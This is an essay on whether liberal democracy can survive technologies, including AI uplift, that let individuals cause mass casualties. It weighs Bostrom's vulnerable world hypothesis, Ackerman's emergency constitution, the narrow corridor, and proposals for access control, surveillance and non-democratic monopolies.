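# Can democracy survive when individuals can cause mass-casualty harm? The case for regulating access to destructive capability

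## The question and the ideas it rests on

In a liberal democracy, voters choose the government and can remove it, and law, courts and individual rights limit its power. Liberal democracies developed when killing thousands of people usually took an army. For about 25 years, technologists, lawyers and philosophers have argued about whether liberal democracy could survive if one person or a small group could do the same. Mass-casualty harm is a deliberate or reckless act that kills many people. The argument is about deaths in the thousands or millions, although most of its historical examples killed far fewer. Destructive capability is whatever lets someone commit such an act: materials, equipment, knowledge or, more recently, help from an AI model.

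### Motive and ability

Mass killing requires both motive and ability. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably cannot build a nuclear weapon or release a plague, so the scarcity of skill and materials has done much to limit the harm such people cause. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suspects that ability and motive are negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague today is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a disciplined temperament and a promising career to lose, and such people seldom want to kill thousands of strangers.

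The expected number of attackers is the number of people able to attack multiplied by the share of them who wish to. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 specialists have the skill and one in a million of them has the wish. The expected number is then 0.01. If a new tool gives the skill to 100 million ordinary people, of whom one in 100,000 has the wish, the expected number is 1,000. The number of people with the skill has grown by a factor of 10,000, and the share with the wish has grown by a factor of ten because the newcomers resemble the general population more than they resemble molecular biologists. Estimating the true figures requires evidence about attackers and about uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using an AI model.

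Some skilled people do want to cause mass harm. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people by releasing the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them killed close to a thousand people, and none used a contagious agent, which Amodei thinks is because such agents are hard to make or obtain.

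Amodei fears that AI will break the correlation by guiding an unskilled person through a long technical process, much as tech support helps a customer fix a computer. He also gives what he considers the best objection, that people may not use the tools even when the tools work. A biological attack might infect the attacker, it does not suit the military fantasies many violent people have, and it could take months of patience that most of them lack. He answers that motives change, that terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have shown plenty of patience, and that the wish to kill as many people as possible and the means to do it need to coincide only once. The objection and the answer could both be right, because such attacks could be rare and still happen. How often they happen matters most if each kills dozens, but a low frequency is little comfort if one could kill millions.

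### Bill Joy's warning

The idea is older than the current AI models. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, set it out in *Why the future doesn’t need us*, published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000 (Joy, 2000). He compared the weapons of the twentieth century with what he expected from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had needed rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large facilities. He expected the new technologies to need neither rare materials nor large facilities: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Joy called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction, and feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals."

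Joy thought two further features made the new technologies worse. They could copy themselves, so a single release might grow without limit, whereas a bomb explodes once. Companies were also developing them for sale, while governments had kept nuclear research largely inside their own laboratories. Ideas can spread freely from person to person, while uranium has to be mined and refined. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski had trained as a mathematician and not as a molecular biologist.

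Joy had helped write the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so his warning was hard to dismiss as hostility to technology. Even a published reply in *The Invisible Future* granted that he was no Luddite and recalled that Einstein and Oppenheimer had given early warnings about nuclear weapons. The essay's forecasts have held up unevenly. Joy thought a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years, but it didn't happen in that time. His view of biology has more support, though "knowledge alone" was too strong. Amodei, writing 26 years later, thinks the materials have become much easier to get but the work still demands great expertise, including practical know-how that can't be found through a search engine.

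Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that humanity should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He acknowledged that enforcement would be difficult because the same research serves medicine, industry and attack. It would need inspection on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories, and people would resist the "loss of privacy and freedom of action". The conflict between safety and liberty was therefore already present in the first well-known statement of the danger.

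### Three ways a democracy could fail

The lawyers Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum trace the problem that destructive individuals pose for democracies to the theory on which liberal states rest. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people submit to the state, which he called Leviathan, for the sake of security. In the liberal version of this bargain, citizens give up some liberty to a state that can protect them, and the protection makes the rest of their liberty worth having. In *The Future of Violence* (2015), Wittes and Blum ask what happens to this bargain in a world of "many-to-many threats", where anyone can attack anyone from anywhere. They argue that governments unable to protect people adequately will lose their legitimacy, according to a summary by the publisher, Hachette Book Group. A review from American University says their proposals begin with more surveillance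 powers for the state.

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, doubted that a terrorist attack could destroy the American state. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) separated the physical threat to the population from the political threat to the regime. He expected that a future strike might kill hundreds of thousands of people, or even millions, but he did not think al Qaeda could replace the American government with its own, even if it destroyed Washington or New York. The survivors would fill the vacant offices and carry on. This argument is persuasive for a single bomb, however large, because the rest of the country would still be standing. Ackerman made an exception for an all-out Soviet missile attack, which would have destroyed every major city at once and forced the survivors to build a government from nothing. A contagious disease that killed a large part of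 the population everywhere might resemble that missile attack more than a single bomb.

A democracy could also survive the attack and ruin itself in response, which Ackerman thought much more likely. In his account, politicians pass repressive laws after each successful attack and promise security. A few years later a different group succeeds, and the public demands even harsher laws. He judged that four or five attacks on the scale of September 11 over half a century would devastate civil liberties by 2050. This could happen even if no politician wanted to be a tyrant, because a government must show frightened citizens that it is in control (Ackerman calls this the reassurance function), and measures taken for that purpose tend to outlast the emergency. He did not treat rights as absolute, since a government that did nothing after an attack would lose public support, but he wanted emergency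 powers to expire.

The remaining way democracy could fail requires no attack. A country might give up its democracy to protect its people if the only reliable way to prevent mass-casualty harm were to watch everybody, or to hand dangerous technology to rulers nobody could vote out. The best-known reason to think this could happen is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, some level of technology will very probably devastate civilization unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger.

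Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. A measure that makes an attack less likely may require institutions no free country would want, but a country that refuses to take it may remain open to an attack and the panic that follows.

### What could be lost

"Losing democracy" can mean several things that are often confused. Citizens may lose particular liberties, such as privacy or freedom from arrest without charge. Courts, legislatures and newspapers may lose the power to check officials. Or citizens may no longer be able to vote the government out.

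During the Second World War, the United States severely violated some of the particular liberties, but elections continued. It imprisoned Japanese Americans in camps, and the Supreme Court upheld the policy in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). President Ford rescinded the detention order in 1976, and Congress voted to compensate the former prisoners in 1988, 44 years after the ruling. The repair was shamefully slow, but it came through institutions that had survived the war. Ackerman, who tells this history, warns that a war on terrorism, unlike the war with Japan, has no obvious end, and so no natural moment for the country to take stock of what it did.

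Limits on government are a separate matter, because a government can detain the same person with or without review. Michael Ignatieff, as described in The New York Review of Books' *John Ashcroft*, argues that a constitutional democracy facing terrorism may restrict rights when necessary, provided that the authorities justify each restriction to the legislature, the courts and a free press. After September 11, President Bush had Jose Padilla, an American citizen, held indefinitely in a naval prison as an "enemy combatant". In 2003 a federal appeals court held that the president could not do so without explicit authority from Congress. If every court had accepted the president's claim to this power, other citizens would have lost protection too, since, as Ackerman observed, anybody can be suspected of helping al Qaeda.

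A country can therefore lose some liberties and keep the vote, but losing them may still put the vote at risk. The constitution of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, granted broad emergency powers, which Ackerman says played a catastrophic role in the Nazi rise to power. Surveillance may also damage democracy without ending elections. Amodei imagines an AI system that reads billions of conversations, lists everyone who disagrees with the government and lets officials stamp out opposition before it grows. Voters in such a country might have no opposition candidates to choose from.

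### The narrow corridor

The account of liberty in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, suits this problem. They define liberty as freedom from violence, intimidation and other demeaning treatment, together with the means to make real choices. Neighbours, clans and warlords can violate it, as well as the state. As MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty* reports, Acemoglu holds that a society too weak to resist its state ends in despotism, while one too strong for its state ends with a government that cannot protect anybody, so liberty survives only in the corridor between the two.

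The book names three conditions after Hobbes's Leviathan. Liberal Currents' *A Fraught and Narrow Corridor for Liberty* describes the Despotic Leviathan as a state with too much power over its society, and the Absent Leviathan as the lack of an effective central state, which leaves people under the local tyrannies of clan, patriarchy and custom. The Shackled Leviathan is a strong state that an organised public keeps within bounds. Staying in the corridor takes constant effort, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place. A review from the Cato Institute explains that the state's power has to grow to meet new demands, and society's power has to grow with it to keep the state in check. On this view, a stronger security service need not make a country less free if the public's control over it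 grows too. Acemoglu puts little trust in clever constitutional design to secure that control, and more in citizens who organise and push back. Ackerman's expiring emergency powers, by contrast, rely on constitutional design.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the corridor to artificial general intelligence, which they define as a system that performs at or above the level of the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They argue that it could push a society out of the corridor on either side. A government with such systems could watch its citizens continuously, predict their behaviour and enforce every rule to the letter, and control could pass to very few people as software replaced officials. The result would be the despotic Leviathan. (Amodei makes the related point that today's autocrats need people to carry out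 their orders, and people sometimes refuse.) If the technology instead spreads faster among private people and groups than within government, the state may lose its legitimacy and its ability to govern, leaving an absent Leviathan.

Bullock and colleagues argue from theory and historical analogy, and they do not measure how wide the corridor is or how close any country is to its edge. The corridor idea also fits the threat from individuals less neatly than it seems to. For Acemoglu and Robinson, society's strength comes from people acting together, and that strength restrains the state. A lone attacker with a pathogen adds nothing to it, and frightened citizens may well ask for less restraint on the state. A country could then have a state that is too weak to stop the attacker but too strong for everyone else to restrain.

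### Controlling access and watching people

How much prevention restricts freedom depends a good deal on what the state controls. Access control sets rules on who may obtain a dangerous material, tool, piece of information or AI model, through licences, screening or secure storage. Preventive policing means watching people closely enough to stop an attack before it happens. A company that makes DNA to order practises access control when it checks orders for parts of dangerous viruses, as does an AI company that blocks its model from helping with biological weapons. A government that reads its citizens' messages to find the next attacker is engaged in preventive policing.

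Access control mostly burdens those who want the dangerous thing, and it can work without anyone knowing what the rest of the population reads, says or believes. Preventive policing has to cover everybody, because anybody could be the attacker, and the information it gathers is just as useful against political opponents. It used to be expensive too, but Bullock and colleagues expect AI to make it cheap, for instance by analysing camera footage continuously, where today an officer looks at the recording after somebody reports a crime. They also accept that public safety may justify limits on who can use the most advanced AI, much as access to dangerous biotechnology is already regulated.

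The line between access control and surveillance can blur. A filter that blocks dangerous answers from an AI model must also examine ordinary users' conversations, even if it keeps no record of them. Joy's relinquishment, although aimed at technologies, would have required inspections of laboratories and computer networks. Access control stays distinct from surveillance only while there is something other than knowledge to regulate, such as a scarce material, a supplier, a machine, or a model that its owner can switch off. If knowledge alone were enough to kill millions, controlling access would mean controlling what people may learn and tell each other, and it would differ little from surveillance.

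There are four competing positions on what a democracy should do. The first is that easy access to destructive capability forces deep limits on freedom, whatever people would prefer. The second is that non-democratic control of dangerous technology, meaning control by people the public cannot remove, is worth accepting to avoid catastrophe. Supporters of access control reply that regulating dangerous things is an ordinary part of democratic government. Critics of centralisation argue that better defences and dispersed power are safer than putting any single authority in charge.

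## The argument that easy mass destruction forces limits on freedom

Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case that easy access to destructive capability forces deep limits on freedom in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, and some grey, for harmful or mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom credits to luck, since nobody has been especially careful about what to invent.

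### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which both reactors and bombs depend on. Physicists later found that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states had nuclear weapons 73 years after Hiroshima. He asks what would have happened if anybody could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

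Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. Even if he and Einstein had convinced President Roosevelt, and the government had closed every university physics department, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. Employees would have leaked the secret, and scientists abroad would have discovered it for themselves.

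Bostrom imagines that after a few cities were destroyed, the government might try to remove the materials. It could not remove all metal, but it could confiscate batteries and window panes, though some people would hide theirs. People would flee the cities, and the state would pay informants, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden goods. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has declined so far that nobody can build another bomb.

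Nobody knows whether there is an undiscovered technology that would make mass destruction easy. But nuclear bombs are hard to build because of physics, which no government controls, and it is difficult to see how an ordinary government would have coped if they had been easy to build.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. As a share of the population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. World output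 fell by about 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below human extinction, at a level just bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic preventive measures.

The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the way the world is now. It has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people so reliably that it becomes virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
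- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way of making states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives are diverse. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Every existing state, including dictatorships, has the first feature. All of them forbid murder, but murders still happen. Leaving the default condition would therefore require more control over individuals than any government has yet had.

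Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability concerns individuals. It exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it. The more destructive the technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If the same five people could spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. Some of the other vulnerabilities he describes involve states that gain by striking first, or billions of people who each add a little to a shared harm.

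Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. In a world of eight billion, that would be over 8,000 people. They would not have to conspire, because hundreds of them, each acting alone, could each destroy a city. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and Bostrom offers no data for it.

### Why the milder remedies are not enough

Bostrom then looks for a remedy that would work against nearly any black ball. Giving up technology altogether would stop the danger, but he considers permanent stagnation a catastrophe in itself. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. That would delay the danger, but it could not prevent it if protection remained much harder than destruction.

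He thinks changing people's motives is no more promising. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with a new technology. Suppose there are 10,000 willing attackers, and the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale. Cutting the willing attackers to 5,000 saves civilization only if the number needed lies between 5,000 and 10,000. That range covers about 0.3 of the scale's four powers of ten, so the risk falls by about 7.5 per cent.

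Secrecy fails when other people can make the same discovery. Limits on materials fail when the ingredients are already everywhere, as glass and batteries are. Deterrence fails against people who do not mind being caught or dying. What remains is preventive policing good enough to stop almost anybody, together with global governance strong enough to make every state carry it out. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single lax country would endanger all the others. Bostrom writes that a country which refused on the ground that its constitution protects privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates. (As far as the hypothesis goes, he adds, one dominant superpower could impose the arrangement on everyone else.)

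This reasoning depends heavily on requiring a remedy that works against every imaginable technology. Each milder measure fails against some imaginable technology, but it doesn't follow that any real technology will defeat them all. Bostrom calls restrictions on materials and equipment a great way to deal with some threats. He recommends access controls such as background checks in certain laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting everybody buy a synthesis machine. His only caveats are that these measures cover just some of the possible dangers and might not work for long.

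### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what sufficient policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could watch any inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. Software interprets the video and sound in real time. If it detects something suspicious, it passes the feed to a "freedom officer", who may ask the wearer for an explanation or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Citizens can take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. The system blurs intimate body parts, and people and software monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of ways a government might use it.

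He calculates that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, continuous monitoring of everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. He thinks the system might even save money at that price by reducing spending on police, courts and prisons. He chose the US$140 threshold for illustration and does not estimate what the system would have cost in 2019. However, he expected the falling price of cameras, storage and computing to make it affordable soon.

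Bostrom argues that a free country that waits for a real danger to appear could have very little warning. A laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill on a huge scale. A reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, so Bostrom considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that anyone who gained control could use immediately. Designers might reduce the risk by requiring several independent bodies to approve each use and by showing officials only what they need to see, but Bostrom leaves open how well this would work.

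Bostrom's conclusions are more cautious than this picture suggests. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He gives no overall verdict on mass surveillance or world government, and says almost nothing about their dangers because he takes them to be well known. He claims to have found one reason in their favour, whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Other writers have stated the claim more strongly. In *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019), an essay in Nautilus, Phil Torres reports Bostrom as arguing that universal surveillance is the only defence against a global catastrophe.

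Surveillance would not stop every black ball either. Bostrom acknowledges that its success depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, whether anyone can see the preparations, and whether they look different from innocent behaviour. If an attack requires a rare material, the state can control the material and leave most people alone. An officer may have no time to notice an attack that takes ten minutes with objects from any kitchen. Universal surveillance is necessary and sufficient only for attacks between these extremes, which use common materials but take slow, recognisable work. Bostrom thinks existing technology could stop a considerable share of Type-1 threats, but he does not try to show how many of those would escape access control.

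### How many innocent people for each plotter

Bostrom also considers a cruder policy for a country without a Panopticon. The government could imprison anyone judged, on "some set of unreliable indicators", to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up "a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter". That ratio roughly matches the 1 per cent threshold, at which 99 innocent people would be imprisoned for every plotter.

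The indicators would have to be extraordinarily accurate to do even that well. Suppose a country of 300 million people has 300 plotters, or one per million, and a detector catches 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging just 0.1 per cent of everybody else. It will flag 297 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people. Each person flagged then has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter, which is a tenth of what Bostrom's own rule requires.

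Catching more of the plotters hardly changes this. Because plotters are so rare, a detector that caught all 300 would still flag about 1,000 innocent people for each of them. To reach Bostrom's figure of 100 innocent people per plotter, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent, or one error for every 10,000 innocent people.

The detector also misses three plotters. If each of them can destroy a city, the country loses three cities but probably survives. But if any one of them can start a pandemic that kills billions, the policy has failed despite imprisoning 300,000 innocent people. To have a 99 per cent chance of catching all the plotters, the detector would have to catch each one with a probability of about 99.997 per cent, assuming that its misses are independent. Lowering the standard of suspicion to reach that rate would flag even more innocent people.

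False alarms are a strong objection to imprisoning people on suspicion but a weak one to watching everybody. Under the Panopticon, a false alarm leads to a second look and seldom to prison. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people every day, officers would have 300,000 feeds to check. At ten minutes each, that is a day's work for about 6,000 officers. The stronger objection to the Panopticon is the power it gives to whoever controls it.

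Bostrom mentions gentler versions in his notes. The state might require tags only for people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern", or bar people under weak suspicion from buying the equipment and materials an attack would need. A ban on buying certain laboratory equipment harms a person much less than prison does, so a free country could tolerate far more false alarms when imposing one.

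### Unfit for the future

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu approach the same danger through moral psychology, arguing in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that it is easier to do harm than to do an equal amount of good. Most of their readers could kill many people on any day by driving a car into a crowd, but very few will ever have the chance to save as many. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which stands only while nearly all its cards are in place and collapses when someone removes one.

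Persson and Savulescu expect that many more people, perhaps millions, will gain the power to destroy life on Earth during this century. They argue that among so many people, some will want to use it. They were replying to John Harris, who in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* had called them "pessimistic, to the point of paranoia" about the benefits of making people cleverer. Harris pointed to vaccines, which can save as many lives as a disease would have taken. Persson and Savulescu answered that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign in every country, whereas spreading an infection takes less medical knowledge than preventing one. Their reply is fair about the effort involved, but the smallpox campaign succeeded, so the advantage of causing harm over preventing it must be smaller for institutions than for individuals.

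The two philosophers doubt that liberal democracy can cope. In *Unfit for the future* (2012), an essay drawn from their book of the same name, they argue that evolution has left people caring mostly about the near future and those close to them, so voters reject sacrifices for strangers and descendants. They also argue against democracy using the jury theorem, which is often used to defend it. Under the theorem, a large majority is almost certain to be right if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but almost certain to be wrong if each is slightly more likely to be wrong.

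Their main example here is climate change, followed by wars over scarce resources. The argument does not easily apply to lone attackers, because protection from attack benefits the voters themselves, and soon. Ackerman feared nearly the opposite problem, that frightened voters would demand too much security. The short-sightedness that Persson and Savulescu describe is more likely before a first attack, when a government has to ask people to pay for precautions against something that has never happened.

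The book also asks citizens to give up privacy so that the state can stop terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. According to Kaj Sotala's *Book review*, it dismisses any moral right to privacy in four pages, after considering only whether breaching someone's privacy violates their property or makes them uncomfortable. Sotala objects that privacy also protects people who do harmless things that others would punish them for, such as gay people in a hostile society. If people could all see each other being careful, behaviour that once seemed normal would begin to look suspicious. Sotala thinks the resulting misery could easily outweigh several nuclear terrorist attacks. That might be right about several attacks, but it is much harder to believe about the billion deaths in Bostrom's definition.

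Crompton, in a 2014 review of *Unfit for the Future*, reports that the book also discusses dictatorship, which could quickly impose measures that voters refuse. Savulescu and Persson, who wrote the book, prefer moral enhancement, which combines education with drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and fair. Crompton replies that citizens whose choices depend on a drug would no longer be free. Andersson, in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*, points out that the people designing and running the programme would have the same moral flaws it is meant to correct. Savulescu and Persson concede the difficulty and say only that the research is worth doing. Even a programme that halved the number of would-be destroyers would, by Bostrom's arithmetic, remove little of the risk.

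### Omniviolence and the AI Leviathan

Like Wittes and Blum, Torres argues that a state unable to stop such attacks from becoming common would lose its justification. The political scientist Daniel Deudney coined the word "omniviolence" for a condition in which very few people can kill very many. Torres illustrates it with a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which three people release ten million tiny armed drones on a city. If one in ten found its target, a million people would die.

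The ratio of three killers to a million dead excludes the people who built the drones. Someone has to make and sell ten million of them, and a seller can ask who wants so many. Torres also has doubts, and accepts that defensive technology may stay ahead, which would make attacks very difficult. The essay proposes letting a superintelligent machine govern in place of politicians, an idea Torres calls fantastical.

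Samuel Hammond, who later wrote with Bullock and Krier about the narrow corridor, thinks widely available AI could push states towards pervasive security or collapse. He made this case in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation. He begins by imagining that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could give up on privacy and adopt new norms, line their walls and underwear with lead, or have the government ban the glasses and inspect everyone's eyewear. He doesn't expect voluntary restraint to last, because each person gains by wearing the glasses whatever the others do.

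Hammond expects dangerous misuse of AI to be rare, but he thinks a small minority can still cause rules to change for everybody. Fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have a peanut allergy, yet many shared places ban peanuts. Nineteen hijackers changed how every passenger boards an aircraft. Hammond argues that if AI brings similar dangers to shops and parks, more and more shared places may operate like airports. He describes liberal democracy as "on a knife edge" between an AI Leviathan that watches everyone and a state that falls apart.

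Companies might do the monitoring instead of the state. In the second essay, Hammond observes that the American constitution restrains the government far more than it restrains companies, so the most invasive monitoring will tend to move into private hands. In the third, he imagines the United States in the 2040s as a patchwork of private cities that scan every arriving vehicle, with little safety outside them. Residents would have lost much of their freedom to the cities' owners rather than to a government, and although they could leave, they could not vote the owners out.

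Hammond also expects some countries to become open societies with capable digital governments, on the model of Estonia. He urges democracies to adopt AI and redesign their institutions before they fall behind. His claim about the knife edge is therefore a warning about slow governments, and it is weaker than Bostrom's claim because it allows that good institutions could keep a country free.

The political scientist Stephen Sims is gloomier in *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* (2026). He argues that cheap drones guided by AI will let small groups strike deep inside a country, and that the states that survive will scan their citizens' messages and reading habits to stop threats early. He writes that liberals will call the result a technological police state, and adds, "They will be right." His main evidence, which he describes in The New Atlantis, is a pair of drone operations in June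 2025, by Ukraine against Russian bombers and by Israel against Iranian air defences. Both attackers were warring states with professional intelligence services. The operations show how vulnerable large countries have become to determined enemies, but they are weak evidence of what a few private people could do.

### Hanson's doubts

All these writers expect small groups to become much more destructive. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias about an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether this is happening. He had not seen anyone produce a data series showing that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs, hacking or the like, although many people in the technology world said they could.

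He also cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one living 200 or 2,000 years earlier, and Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. One of Hanson's readers objected that a thief does not pay what a weapon cost to build. That is true, but a state can guard its warheads against theft without surveilling its citizens.

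Bostrom's urn provides the best reply to Hanson. A black ball would be a sudden discovery, so we would expect a flat trend beforehand. Nobody could have told from a chart of bombings in 1933 whether nuclear weapons would be easy or hard to make. If they had been easy, the first sign in the data might have been a ruined city, when it would have been too late to start building defences.

The reply is sound, but if a flat trend cannot count against the hypothesis, the case for it has to rest on a judgement about technologies nobody has discovered. The same reasoning also supports fears about government. No data series shows a trend towards a permanent world tyranny, yet Bostrom accepts that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Hanson's broader complaint was that "bad cases make bad law". He doubted that anyone could weigh unlikely disasters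 that would justify more government against those that would justify less, and he thought Bostrom should have looked as hard for new dangers in strong governance as for new benefits.

Let *p* be the probability of a black ball that only universal surveillance could stop, *s* the probability that the surveillance would stop it, and *t* the extra probability of lasting tyranny that comes from building the system. If devastation and lasting tyranny are equally bad, building the system makes sense only when *p* × *s* exceeds *t* by enough to make up for the everyday loss of privacy. Bostrom suggests *t* could even be negative, since a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a reckless one begun in a panic. But he puts no number on *p* or *t*, and without numbers the hypothesis cannot show that a democracy should build a Panopticon. It does strengthen the case for precautions that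 would be worth having even if the hypothesis were false, such as monitored DNA synthesis, because they restrict freedom only slightly.

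## The proposal to accept non-democratic control, and the record of such governments

Bostrom's hypothesis calls for much stronger policing and global governance, but it does not require voters to control either. A dominant superpower could impose both, and Bostrom adds that it would not have to limit itself to legitimate means. He does not recommend this, but a few other writers have come closer to recommending it. They argue that people should accept rulers nobody can remove if the alternative is the ruin of civilization.

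### The case for a monopoly

Felix Choussat's essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* (2025), published on the forum LessWrong, states the trade most plainly. An offence-dominant weapon costs far less to use than to defend against. Choussat expects artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to make several such weapons possible, and expects the cost of training it to fall quickly. Two governments might have the technology at first, but some years later a company could afford it, and eventually a small group could too. With enough owners, one will be a terrorist, an irrational leader or somebody who loses control of the system.

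Choussat doubts that defences could keep up, though supporters of decentralised defence disagree. Cold War-style mutual deterrence might restrain two or three owners, but it becomes less reliable with each new one. Choussat concludes that some authority must get the technology first and use its lead to stop anyone else from building a dangerous version. The most likely candidates are the American and Chinese governments, which might nationalise the AI companies and take over the supply chain. The public could still use AI for most purposes once the authority had removed the dangerous abilities. For example, a medical research system would design drugs but refuse to design pathogens.

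The second half of the essay considers life under such a monopoly, even one controlled by a handful of people. Superintelligence should make the world so productive that the rulers could give everyone a good life with a very small share of output. If output grew a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it would equal everything the world produces today. Most people care at least slightly about strangers, so Choussat thinks a few mildly altruistic rulers would be enough. More ruthless rulers might want to keep everything, but they could not safely get rid of the generous ones, who would have the same weapons and could threaten to retaliate. Choussat compares this to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons deter the United States even though American conventional forces are far stronger.

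The threat that protects the generous rulers also endangers everyone else. Suppose ten rulers can each destroy civilization, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of doing so through madness, miscalculation or a failed bluff. The chance of disaster is then about 1 per cent a year and 63 per cent over a century. Choussat hopes that superintelligent systems would enforce agreements between the rulers more reliably than people can, which would reduce the risk.

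Choussat calls this outcome "probably ok" but would prefer a settlement that guaranteed everyone's welfare and political rights from the start. The essay defends the monopoly as bearable and as the way most likely to keep such weapons from spreading.

### Jonas and the benign tyrant

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas considered whether a well-intentioned tyranny might be needed to save people from their own technology. As Chacón Aguirre (2023) explains in *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age*, Jonas thought technology had given people the power to destroy the foundations of life, and with it a duty to protect humanity's distant future. He called for "politically imposed social discipline" and was open in principle to Plato's "noble lie", a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. Critics have accused him of proposing an ecological dictatorship.

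According to *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014), Jonas feared a gradual catastrophe from growing production, consumption and population more than a nuclear war, because the fear of death already gives people a reason to avoid war. They feel no such fear for descendants they will never meet. Jonas wanted them to cultivate that fear by imagining what could go wrong and by giving predictions of doom priority over predictions of bliss. A tyrant might be useful if voters refused to make sacrifices for the unborn, but preventing a mass-casualty attack protects the voters too.

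Dinneen argues that Jonas wrote about tyrants and noble lies to frighten readers into changing while they still had a choice, not to advocate tyranny. Jonas's basic rule, that people must never gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole", also supports tyranny less than it first seems to. A permanent dictatorship might secure humanity's existence by sacrificing its essence, and the rule appears to forbid that sacrifice as well as the risk of extinction.

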